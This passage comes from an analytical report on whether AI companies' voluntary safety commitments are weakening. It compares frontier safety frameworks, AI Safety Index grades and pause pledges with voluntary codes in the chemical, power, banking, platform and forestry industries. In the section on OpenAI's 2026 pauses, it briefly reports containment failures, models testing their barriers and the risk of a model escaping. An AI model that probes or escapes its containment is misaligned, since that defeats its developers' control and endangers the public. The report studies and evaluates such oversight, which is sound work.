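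The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Including Apple, which joined in 2024, the overall average was 53%. Average compliance among signatories fell as the pledge grew, even if no company loosened its practices. This could be adverse selection, with later signatories more interested in the reputation than in the work. Wang and colleagues think it more likely that the promises already fit the first group's business. Inflection's score supports this explanation to some extent, because the company signed in July but scored only 37%, well below the September average. The other six July signatories had the six highest scores, and all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum.

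The study looked at companies at only one point in time, so it cannot show whether they were becoming more alike. It also cannot show how much the pledge changed what companies did. For example, every company met the indicator for reporting what its models can do, but companies advertise that anyway.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, has examined the wording of the twelve published frameworks in much more detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company received a lower score for writing that it "may consider" a measure than for writing that it would take it, so the scores partly reflect how much discretion each company keeps.

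Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard, and AI risk management is much younger than aviation safety.

They also calculated the score a company would get if it adopted the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion. Suppose one company scores 60% for audits and 20% for testing, while another scores 10% and 50%. Their averages are 40% and 30%, but a company with the first's audits and the second's testing would score 55%. Across all 65 criteria, the combined score was 54%, three times the median. On 16 criteria, the best provision came from a company outside the five leading developers. G42, for instance, promises yearly external audits of its compliance, and Nvidia promises regular safety drills. Smaller developers may find such promises easier to make because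 they face less pressure to carry them out.

On the same scores, a company that copied the least demanding provision on every criterion would score no higher than Cohere's 8%. The median framework is 10 points above that limit and 36 points below what companies could reach by copying the best of one another's provisions. Most frameworks are already weak, so copying could raise scores more than it could lower them.

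These scores are weak evidence of what companies do. A company can earn credit for a threshold set too high to have any effect, and a careful company with a vague document will score badly. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which ranked third. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its policy, before the company dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did.

Two companies revised their frameworks while the researchers were working, and both weakened some promises without a clear justification. In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised outside testing of its safeguards and immediate notice to law enforcement in certain emergencies. In the final August version, it dropped the promise of outside testing, said only that it "may" notify law enforcement, and left out the draft's specific capability thresholds. Between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, whose hacking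 abilities exceeded those thresholds. The timing does not look good, although the draft covered only future models, so xAI had arguably never promised to hold Grok 4 to the thresholds.

Google DeepMind's earlier framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration. The September 2025 version refers only to substantial acceleration over "historical rates". The company also replaced a promise to update its safety arguments with a statement that it may do so if it considers this necessary. Stelling and colleagues count a new provision for comparing the company's risks with competitors' as a further weakening. But Williams and colleagues at GovAI noticed that the same revision deleted a broader sentence making Google DeepMind's protocols depend on what others did, so careful readers can disagree about whether this change weakened or strengthened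 the framework.

### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

SaferAI had rated companies once before, in 2024, but that round covered all their public documents, not just their frameworks, so the two sets of scores are hard to compare. The Future of Life Institute has a longer record, with four editions of its AI Safety Index since 2024. Each time, the institute collects evidence on company practices in six areas, and a panel of outside experts gives each company a letter grade in each area. The institute converts the grades to numbers, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, and averages them. The table shows the six companies that appear in all four editions, from the *AI Safety Index 2024* to the Summer 2026 edition.

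| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Average | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |
| Spread | 1.48 | 2.02 | 1.57 | 2.01 |

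The spread in scores is larger than in 2024, and the three leaders, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have all improved. Convergence on the least careful company would have narrowed the spread and lowered the top scores. The gap between the leaders' average and that of the other three companies was 0.83 in 2024, 1.20 in Summer 2025, 1.22 in Winter 2025 and 1.37 in Summer 2026. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, written for the institute in December 2025, Cumming (2025) described a growing divide between the leaders and the rest, although by these figures most of the widening had happened by that July.

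The average grade fell between the last two editions, and Z.ai and xAI account for most of the fall. The leading companies' grades each fell by only 0.01 to 0.07, which is too little to mean much when a handful of reviewers give the grades.

The institute changed its method between editions, which makes small differences even less reliable. The number of indicators rose from 33 in the *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) to 35 that winter and 37 the next summer. The panel varied between six and eight reviewers, who could weight the indicators as they saw fit. The two indicators added in 2026 cover safety incidents and military work, which earlier panels had not been asked to grade. Recent editions have also given reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation, which may have helped Z.ai and DeepSeek in the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

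Companies can also gain or lose points depending on how much they tell the institute. In 2026 xAI did not answer the institute's survey, for the first time since the first edition, and its scores fell most in governance and information sharing. Meta, which had not answered in the previous round, answered this time and its score rose. Some of each change probably reflects what the companies disclosed, though their practices may also have changed.

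The index also has critics. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which came last in 2026, said the method penalises companies that release open-weight models, since customers can add their own controls. That might explain a low grade for safeguards, but not Mistral's failure to publish the framework it promised in Seoul.

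### Better documents, weaker testing

The index grades companies' frameworks separately from the tests they run. Recently, framework grades have risen while some testing grades have fallen. In 2024 the best framework grade was Anthropic's D+, and Meta and xAI each got an F. By Summer 2026 Anthropic had a B-, Meta a C- and xAI a D. (The institute uses SaferAI's list of indicators to grade frameworks, so its scores are not fully independent of SaferAI's.) In risk assessment, which covers testing, Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from a B to a C+ between the last two editions.

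Trials of biological risk with human participants, which measure how much a model helps real people with a dangerous task, became rarer. In Summer 2025 Anthropic was the only one of seven companies to have run them. A year later, the Future of Life Institute found that no company had run them on the flagship model it assessed. On this practice, the companies converged at the lowest level. Anthropic's stated doubts about long studies concern slow and ambiguous results, not competition. The effect on safety is the same whatever the reason, but requiring rivals to run the trials would not make the results arrive sooner.

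Outside testing has gaps too. OpenAI told the institute more than other companies did about the timing of its external tests and internal use. It disclosed that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad use inside the company. Companies that disclosed nothing might have done worse.

### Promises that the leaders weakened

In the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined frameworks "across the board". Another reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said in the institute's summary that companies now planned to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

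The finding covers different kinds of changes. Anthropic openly replaced its promise, OpenAI added its competitor clause, and the reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided an earlier commitment. They said less about what Meta had changed. A count of provisions would miss most of these changes. In December 2025, METR listed all four companies among the nine whose frameworks gave conditions for halting deployment, and among the eight whose frameworks gave conditions for halting development.

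This is the strongest evidence in the documents for downward convergence. The companies that had promised most about pausing moved closer to those that had promised nothing, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, which have no published framework. But the order of events does not suggest they were copying the least careful companies. Anthropic, which has had the top overall grade in every edition of the index, was the first of the leaders to write a broad competitor clause, and the others followed. No careless rival had overtaken a paused developer when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

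The leaders have also moved toward laxer rivals on military work. Between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta reversed earlier bans and joined xAI and Mistral in seeking defence contracts. Not all of them went as far as xAI, which has committed to military use "without ideological constraints". Anthropic lost a contract because it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, out of concern about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. People disagree about whether a ban on military work is a safety measure at all, and government demand, rather than imitation, could explain the change.

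### Safeguards against biological misuse

In 2025 Anthropic added an expensive safeguard on its own, and its main rivals followed. If companies always matched their least careful rival, Anthropic would soon have dropped it.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under its ASL-3 safeguards, although it was not sure that the model needed them. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had begun preparing the safeguards while its best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet require them. To defend against people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, Anthropic made the model harder to jailbreak (trick into ignoring its rules), looked for jailbreaks that succeeded anyway, and kept improving its defences as it found new ones. It did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula for the nerve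 agent sarin, or every narrow trick that gets one answer out of the model.

OpenAI took a similar step on 17 July, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. As a precaution, it treated the system as having "High" biological and chemical capability and switched on the matching safeguards. At the start of August, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with extra safeguards after its tests set off an early warning for the same kind of danger. Within about ten weeks, all three companies had interpreted uncertain evidence about weapons cautiously.

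The companies may not have been copying one another. Their models were reaching similar abilities at about the same time, and OpenAI had written its "High" threshold before Anthropic acted. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic claims some of the credit, saying that others have built filters similar to its own against biological weapons. Anthropic benefits from this account. Its claim to have influenced other companies' frameworks is easier to check. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within about eight months of Anthropic's, which is consistent with copying, but METR had proposed the idea to the whole industry.

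Even if neither company copied the other, Anthropic kept its safeguards in place for the eight weeks before OpenAI introduced its own. Anthropic's competitor clause might have given it an excuse to lower them. Nobody had shown that a rival had met the clause's conditions, but OpenAI had said that some of its models were close to giving novices meaningful help. However, Anthropic narrowed its standard for protecting model weights eight days before the release, so it strengthened one part of its safeguards and weakened another for the same model.

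Whistleblowing policies are a clearer example of companies copying a stronger practice. In Summer 2025 OpenAI was the only one of the seven companies in the index that had published its full policy, and it had done so only after the press revealed that the policy restricted what former staff could say. The institute urged Anthropic and others to match it. By that winter Anthropic had promised to publish its own, and by Summer 2026 it had. Google DeepMind and Meta had shared some details with the institute. Publishing a policy is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, though, and the reviewers found that OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's and Meta's records on whistleblowing fell short of their policies.

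### Models that can hack

In 2026 companies began to restrict access to models that were very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI moved first, adding safeguards in February when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity. Anthropic then went further by not releasing its Mythos model to the public. Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and could write working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for under $50 a run. Anthropic waited until June to release a successor, Fable 5, with safeguards.

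Within days of Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it on national security grounds. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day. It also reports that the government had decided to restrict access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back is evidence that a leading company will give up sales for safety when the danger is obvious. The government imposed the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, so they are not evidence of voluntary restraint. They also make it hard to know whether Anthropic's restraint would have lasted. If OpenAI had released an equally capable model to everyone, Anthropic would have had to choose between loosening its limits and losing customers, but the government intervened before that could happen.

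### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused some of its own work twice in 2026, when no rival had any duty to stop. On 18 August, while it dealt with the Hugging Face breach, it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*). A broader twelve-day pause, which began on 20 September, covered all training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models.

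The company also changed its practices. It says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models constantly test the barriers around them. A central system can also cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

A company's written promises and its conduct can evidently move in opposite directions. In July, the institute listed OpenAI among the companies that had weakened their pledges to pause, using evidence that ended on 3 June. Within three months, OpenAI had paused twice, which was more than its documents alone would have suggested. xAI, by contrast, had said in its draft framework that it would share test results, but it released Grok 4 without them.

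The pauses are weaker evidence about competition than they appear. OpenAI was responding to failures of its own systems, for which it could face lawsuits, angry customers and new regulation whatever its rivals did. Its competitor clause would have been a poor excuse, because a rival's careless training does not make it safer for OpenAI to let its own model escape. A company has less of a self-interested reason to stop when the danger falls mainly on strangers, such as the victims of a weapon that its model helped to build. The pauses were also short, about four weeks altogether, and the first covered only part of OpenAI's training. Still, they show that fear of losing ground does not always prevent a leading company from stopping.

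### Which promises moved, and toward whom

The companies' overall scores fairly clearly do not meet the three tests for downward convergence. The gap between leaders and laggards widened after 2024 and the leaders' grades rose, so there is no general movement toward the weakest that a rival's example could explain. But an average over 37 indicators can hide a change in one important promise. Anthropic's framework grade rose from a C+ to a B- in the same half-year that it gave up its promise to pause.

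The table therefore takes the promises and practices one at a time.

| Promise or practice | Direction | Who moved | Were they following a less careful company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing whatever rivals do | Weaker | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta | Anthropic cited rivals in general, but it moved first |
| Trials with human participants | Weaker | Anthropic | It ended up level with its rivals, but gave other reasons |
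| Refusing military work | Weaker | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta | They moved toward xAI and Mistral, perhaps because of government demand |
| Outside testing of safeguards | Weaker | xAI | No, xAI was already among the less careful |
| Publishing a framework | Stronger | Three companies had one in August 2024, twelve by December 2025 | No, most followed earlier frameworks and the Seoul promise |
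| Safeguards against biological misuse | Stronger | Anthropic, then OpenAI and Google | No |
| Publishing a whistleblowing policy | Stronger | Anthropic | No, it followed OpenAI |
| Containing models during training | Stronger | OpenAI | No, it was responding to its own failures |

The first three rows come closest to downward convergence, because in each, companies that had promised or done more moved toward those that had promised or done less. The change to the promise to pause is the most worrying, because that promise matters most if everything else fails and because Anthropic gave its rivals' likely behaviour as a main reason for the change. Even there, Anthropic was guarding against a rival it expected to be careless, and no company has shown that it loosened its rules in response to an identifiable move by a less careful one.

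Companies mostly strengthened measures that are easy to adopt or that protect the companies themselves, such as publishing a policy or containing their own models. They weakened the promise that could hurt their business most, which was to stop while competitors continue. Biological safeguards are an exception, because filters cost money, annoy some legitimate users, and mostly protect people who aren't customers.

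Companies do not seem to follow those with low scores. xAI's grade fell by almost half between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, while Meta, which had been just behind it, improved. Companies may instead follow Anthropic, which has the best grades. If others use its new policy as an excuse to weaken their own, as Williams and Freund feared, the companies will have converged downward.

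## When have voluntary codes in other industries weakened?

Chemical makers, electricity companies, banks and online platforms have all signed voluntary codes that demanded or achieved less than their supporters hoped. Their records help show whether careful members copied careless ones or something else went wrong.

A code's average standard can fall even if no company changes its conduct. Suppose a code has three members whose conduct scores 8, 5 and 2 out of 10, an average of 5. If the strictest member drops to 2 because the laxest gets away with it, the average falls to 3, and only this case is downward convergence. If the strictest member resigns instead, the average falls to 3.5. If all three stay and a fourth company joins with a score of 2, it falls to 4.25. Strict members that might resign need a reason to stay. A lax company that joins for the good name is a case of adverse selection,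 and the remedy is to screen applicants or expel members that don't improve.

### Responsible Care

A gas release at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Except for people living within a few miles of a plant, the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, started the Responsible Care code in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

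Members promised to follow ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 practices in areas such as pollution, plant safety and relations with neighbours. The codes specified which activities companies should carry out, but not what results they should achieve. For example, the pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no amount. King and Lenox pointed out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

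Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. According to Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002), companies at first had no deadline for putting the codes into practice, and only the consultant who added up the results knew how any one member was doing. The association says it has never expelled a member, although some reportedly resigned under pressure to improve. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason for this approach, because it limits how far competitors may punish one another.

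Members responded to the codes very differently. Nash describes a study, begun in 1995, of 16 mid-sized firms. Some mostly wrote down what they already did, and some used the programme for publicity. Others changed how they designed and sold products, and the most committed spent heavily and spoke of a new way of thinking. All 16 began to audit the safety of the companies that transported their chemicals. One round of interviews can't show whether the committed firms were becoming less committed, but the firms still differed widely five or six years after signing.

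### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox could measure the results because American law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals. They used reports from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They compared each plant's releases with those expected of a plant of its size in its line of business.

Members polluted more for their size and type of business than non-members did. Under one statistical method, members also improved more slowly, but under a stricter one the difference was not significant. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies that had not joined.

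Companies that join may differ from those that don't in ways that also affect pollution, so simply comparing the two groups can mislead. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) partly addressed this by looking at each company's other plants. Suppose political pressure in New Jersey makes joining more attractive to Dow Chemical. Dow's Louisiana plant then also becomes a member's plant, for a reason that doesn't directly affect pollution there. Using data on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so members' plants were three to four years behind comparable plants.

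The 15.9% is a gap, not a rise from one year to the next, and many members' plants were still getting cleaner. The size of the gap is also uncertain. An earlier draft of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found a smaller increase, and only in some versions of its analysis. It also reports that members' air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year in the 1990s, against 2.6% for non-members. Members look better in the raw figures, so the conclusion that they did worse depends on the method of finding comparable plants. That method assumes, for example, that cleaner technology at one Dow plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up another. Neither the draft nor the final paper found that membership led the average plant to pollute less.

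*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same two economists, examined 2,963 plants over the same years and found that the programme did reduce accidents. An explosion destroys a company's own plant, kills its workers and, after Bhopal, embarrasses the whole industry, whereas routine releases mostly harm other people, few of whom know about them. AI companies have similarly favoured measures that protect themselves.

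King and Lenox offered an explanation for the poor record on pollution in which membership works like insurance. A company accused of damaging the environment can point to its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice, and outsiders who cannot see what each member does will give all of them some credit. This protection gives members less reason to be careful. The effect differs from downward convergence because a member would cut its effort whether or not it knew that others were doing the same.

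### Did Responsible Care attract the worst polluters?

King and Lenox concluded that opportunism had left Responsible Care with a disproportionate number of poor performers. Their evidence for adverse selection is weaker than that suggests, because the chemical industry's trade association, founded in 1872, imposed the code on companies that already belonged to it. Most of the 130 firms they counted as members in 1990 had presumably joined for lobbying or technical advice, so their pollution doesn't show much about which firms the code attracted.

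The number of member firms in King and Lenox's sample grew to 160 by 1996, and the newcomers are a better test. King and Lenox found little evidence that they differed from existing members, and no sign that dirty companies were rushing to join or that clean ones were leaving to protect their reputations. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger judged that firms with more trouble cutting pollution were more likely to take part. Such firms may have wanted advice from better-run competitors, and these figures can't distinguish that motive from a wish to hide poor performance.

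The association gradually tightened its oversight. From 1994, members could invite a team of industry managers and outsiders to check that the company had the required procedures, though not whether the procedures worked. About half the members had done this by July 2000. Each company owned its report and decided who saw it. The association also began ranking members on parts of the code and circulating the list among them.

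When Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the research, the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and a security programme that outsiders would verify. The requirement that every participant obtain independent certification dates from 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. A federal report cited in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* found that King's research helped bring about the change. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger limit their warning to schemes without such certification, so the 15.9% figure doesn't show what Responsible Care achieves now.

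### Does the threat of expulsion keep the worst companies out?

Lenox and Nash (2003) examined this question in four trade-association programmes, using data on more than 4,000 American firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. More polluting firms were more likely to join at least one programme, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had expelled members for breaking the rules, and the others had not.

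The two researchers offered expulsion as a likely explanation but did not claim to have proved it. They compared only four programmes, which differed in many other ways. Cause and effect could also run in the other direction. Trade associations depend on members' fees, so they have a standing reason to keep everybody in, but an association whose members are mostly clean can expel a dirty one without losing much income.

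Chemical distributors, who buy from manufacturers and deliver to customers, show what it takes for expulsion to work. Their association launched its own code in 1991 and suspended several companies for missing the first reporting deadline. In 1995 it ended the memberships of three companies for refusing an outside review of their policies. In 1998 it voted to require on-site audits by an outside firm, and nine more companies lost their membership for refusing them.

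Distributors accepted audits by their association because of their suppliers. Responsible Care required chemical manufacturers to check the distributors they used, so a distributor with many suppliers faced many different audits. A single audit by the association saved everyone trouble, and a distributor that failed to satisfy its suppliers could lose their business. Nash observes that the chemical manufacturers were stricter with their trading partners than with one another. The American textile makers' environmental code was optional and depended on customers. About a third of the association's members adopted it, mostly companies that supplied brands such as Levi's and The Gap, which had codes of their own.

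A company that joins an AI pledge for its good name faces no similar danger, because the Seoul signatories have no body that could expel anyone. Even if they had one, an expelled frontier developer would keep its models and customers, unless large customers such as banks and governments refused to buy from companies that were not on the list of signatories.

### Climate Challenge

In 1993 President Clinton promised to return American greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000. Electricity companies, which produced a large share of those emissions, feared new regulation. In 1994 their trade associations agreed a voluntary programme with the US Department of Energy, which acknowledged that an effective voluntary effort might make legislation unnecessary.

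Each company signed an agreement to reduce, avoid or capture emissions by 2000, chose its own target, and reported its progress every year. The department reviewed the reports but could not penalise a company that missed its target, and any company could leave at any time. By 2000, 124 agreements covered companies that had produced about 60% of the industry's carbon emissions in 1990.

*Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) compared 62 companies that signed a voluntary agreement at its launch ceremony in March 1995, 21 that signed later and 49 that never signed. The study found that, over the life of the programme, participants as a whole did not differ significantly from non-participants in carbon emissions per unit of electricity. But companies that joined early cut their emissions significantly more than non-participants did, while those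 that joined late did not.

Early and late joiners had different reasons to join. Early joiners tended to be large and well known, to belong to the trade association, and to operate where politicians were more favourable to environmental regulation. They had already invested in cleaner plants, and the department had suggested that early cuts might earn credit under a future law. Late joiners had invested less in pollution controls than both early joiners and companies that never joined. Staying out had meanwhile become embarrassing. Nine months after the launch, a non-profit organisation put Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not signed up.

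This is the best evidence of adverse selection in any of the four cases. Companies with poor records joined once membership had a good reputation, and then behaved much like non-members. The lower scores of later signatories to the White House AI pledge fit this pattern, though differences in their businesses may explain the scores.

The size of the effect on early joiners is much harder to believe. According to Delmas and Montes-Sancho's model, a company that emitted 0.69 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour in 1996 would have emitted 0.204 tons in 2000 if it had joined early. A 70% cut in four years would have meant replacing most of its power stations. Participants as a whole also did no better than non-participants, which is strange given that three-quarters of them were early joiners. The estimates are probably imprecise, and the difference between early and late joiners is more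 credible than its estimated size.

Early joiners do not seem to have slackened because some other members were doing very little. They knew that nobody would be punished, yet over the programme's life they still cut more than non-participants. Delmas and Montes-Sancho did not test whether the early joiners' efforts declined after the late joiners arrived, so they may have declined somewhat.

### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

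Forty-three banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in April 2021 under the UN Environment Programme's finance initiative. Members promised to bring the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050. Each bank had 18 months from joining to set 2030 targets consistent with limiting global warming to 1.5°C, starting with the most polluting sectors. The banks measured and reported their own progress. The UN staff who supported the alliance could not fine a bank or order it to stop lending to a coal company.

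Membership grew to more than 140 banks. GLS, a small German bank that specialises in ethical lending, left in 2023 because other members were still financing fossil fuels. Its departure is the clearest case in these codes of a strict member leaving because others were lax.

A different set of departures ended the alliance, beginning with Goldman Sachs in December 2024. By 7 January 2025 the other five of America's six largest banks had also left. Canada's biggest banks followed within weeks, and several Japanese banks left in March. When the American banks left, Republican state officials had been investigating them over their membership since 2022, and a president hostile to climate policy was about to take office. The banks said they would pursue their climate goals on their own.

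In April 2025 the remaining members voted to loosen the rules. A bank's targets no longer had to fit a 1.5°C path and could instead aim to keep warming "well below" 2°C, the weaker of the two goals in the Paris climate agreement. HSBC still left in July, and Barclays and UBS left in August. The alliance suspended its activities at the end of August and closed on 3 October.

The order of events here suggests that members lowered a standard in response to other members leaving. After some banks left, those that stayed voted for a rule that a reluctant bank could more easily accept. But the departing banks were also responding to political pressure, and some of those that stayed may have wanted a looser rule anyway because the world was not on a 1.5°C path. The vote also set only a minimum, so banks could keep stricter targets.

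Underdal's law holds that an agreement requires only what its least willing indispensable party will accept. It usually explains why a text is weak when the parties sign it. The alliance's members accepted a fairly demanding text, and the push to weaken it came four years later, because any member could leave without penalty. The alliance's reach depended so much on large American banks that losing them put pressure on the rule. A strict member could vote against weakening it but could not veto the change.

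### The EU's disinformation code

Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed the first version of the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018. Two years later the European Commission found that signatories were applying it unevenly. A much longer version followed in June 2022, with 34 signatories. Its 44 commitments and 128 measures covered topics such as fake accounts, political advertising, access to data for researchers and work with fact-checkers.

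Signatories did not have to accept the whole code. Each listed the commitments and measures it was taking on and answered only for those. This made some sense, because an advertising firm cannot promise anything about search results, but it also let a platform leave out a measure that plainly applied to it. The large platforms reported on themselves every six months. The Commission could criticise a report, as it did with Twitter's in February 2023, but it could not enforce the code.

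Twitter withdrew that May, after Elon Musk had bought the company. By then it was among the weaker performers, so its departure, if anything, raised the group's average performance.

The code changed more when it gained some legal force. In February 2025 the Commission recognised it under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires very large platforms to reduce risks such as disinformation. From 1 July 2025, regulators could consider a platform's adherence when judging whether it obeyed the law, and independent auditors would check the commitments it had accepted. Before this, the signatories revised their lists of commitments, and the large platforms as a group signed up to fewer measures than in 2022. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would not build fact-checks into its search results or YouTube, and withdrew from the commitments on fact-checking.

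This is a fairly pure case of hollowing out, since the code kept nearly all its text and most of its important members while those members promised less. The effect on the platforms' conduct is less certain. If a platform dropped a measure it had never carried out, its list of commitments became more accurate and nothing changed for its users. Things did get worse wherever a platform dropped a measure because auditors were coming and then stopped doing the work. Critics of voluntary codes and defenders of these platforms could both cite the timing in support of their view.

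In the same month that Google refused, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, shortly before a new administration took office that regarded such programmes as censorship. Google may have felt freer to refuse after Meta's announcement, or both companies may have been responding to the new administration, and these explanations are hard to separate.

### Who moved, who left and who joined

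| Code | Strict members moved toward lax ones | Strict members left | Lax members joined without changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Not shown, although members on average did worse than comparable non-members | No sign of it by 1996 | Poor performers belonged from the start, and newcomers were no worse |
| Climate Challenge | No sign of it among early joiners | Nobody tested this | Yes, the late joiners |
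| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | The remaining members voted for a looser rule after others left | GLS did, in 2023 | Unknown |
| EU disinformation code | Large platforms accepted fewer measures, perhaps partly in imitation | No, the main departure was a weak performer | Unknown, since members chose what to accept |

The strongest evidence is of lax companies joining voluntary codes, or staying in them, without changing. The two codes that show this were flawed from the beginning because companies set their own goals and faced no consequences for doing little. There is little evidence that strict members sank to the level of lax ones, and in the two cases that come closest, governments were pushing several members in the same direction at once.

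Researchers could reach conclusions about the chemical and electricity companies only because American law already required those companies to report their pollution. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI is one of them, because no law requires every developer to publish a comparable figure for how much dangerous help its models give. Outsiders would therefore find it much harder to tell if companies had joined an AI pledge for the reputation and changed nothing.

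## When have voluntary standards in other industries become stricter?

Voluntary standards sometimes hold or become stricter. Between 2008 and 2016, the written rules of America's two main forest certification schemes became stricter, even though landowners could choose the easier one. American nuclear power companies have sent staff to inspect one another's plants for more than forty years. After a factory collapse in Bangladesh in 2013, Western clothing brands made their suppliers fix thousands of dangerous buildings.

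### How to measure strictness

Scholars who studied the same forestry schemes have variously reported that standards raced to the bottom, rose steadily, converged or diverged. *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?* (Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott, 2020) found that these scholars often disagreed because they measured strictness in different ways. The paper separates three measures, which the table illustrates with invented examples.

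| Measure | Question | Forestry example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Does the standard cover the issue at all? | It has a section on streams | It has a section on cyberattacks |
| Prescriptiveness | Does it require something definite? | Loggers must leave trees standing beside a stream, or need only "consider" the stream | The company must test a model before release, or "may" test it |
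| Performance level | How much does it demand? | A strip 10 metres wide, or 30 | Filters that stop 80% of dangerous requests, or 99% |

A standard can become stricter on one measure and laxer on another. A company that added cyberattacks to its safety framework but changed "will test" to "may test" throughout would widen the framework's scope and weaken its testing commitments. METR's counts of which elements appear in AI companies' frameworks come closest to measuring scope, while SaferAI's scores, which are lower for companies that write "may consider", also reflect prescriptiveness. Performance levels are the hardest to compare because few frameworks state them in numbers.

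Judge-Lord and his colleagues compared written requirements but not how rigorously anyone audits or enforces them, so a scheme could score well on all three measures and change little in the forest.

### Forest certification

After governments failed to agree on a binding forest convention at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, leading environmental groups turned to labels for wood from well-managed forests, hoping to achieve more that way (Cashore, Auld and colleagues, 2007, *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?*). This led to the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC). The American forest industry's trade association responded with the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), which was friendlier to industry. Competing schemes like these now cover about a third of America's commercially harvested timberland.

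Campaigners gained influence through the companies that buy wood. If a large buyer accepts only certified products, whoever writes the certification rules has some power over every landowner who wants to sell to it. Greenpeace, for instance, campaigned for years against Kimberly-Clark, the maker of Kleenex, until the company agreed in 2009 to use more FSC-certified fibre.

The sociologist Christine Overdevest argued in 2010 that competition was pushing industry-backed forest certification schemes up toward the standards of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), as public comparisons exposed the weaker schemes. Judge-Lord and colleagues tested this kind of claim by comparing the American standards of the FSC and its industry-backed rival on 48 social and environmental issues from 2008 to 2016. The two covered much the same issues, and their scope barely changed. Both became more prescriptive,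 but the FSC did so faster, so the gap between them grew, a pattern the researchers call upward divergence.

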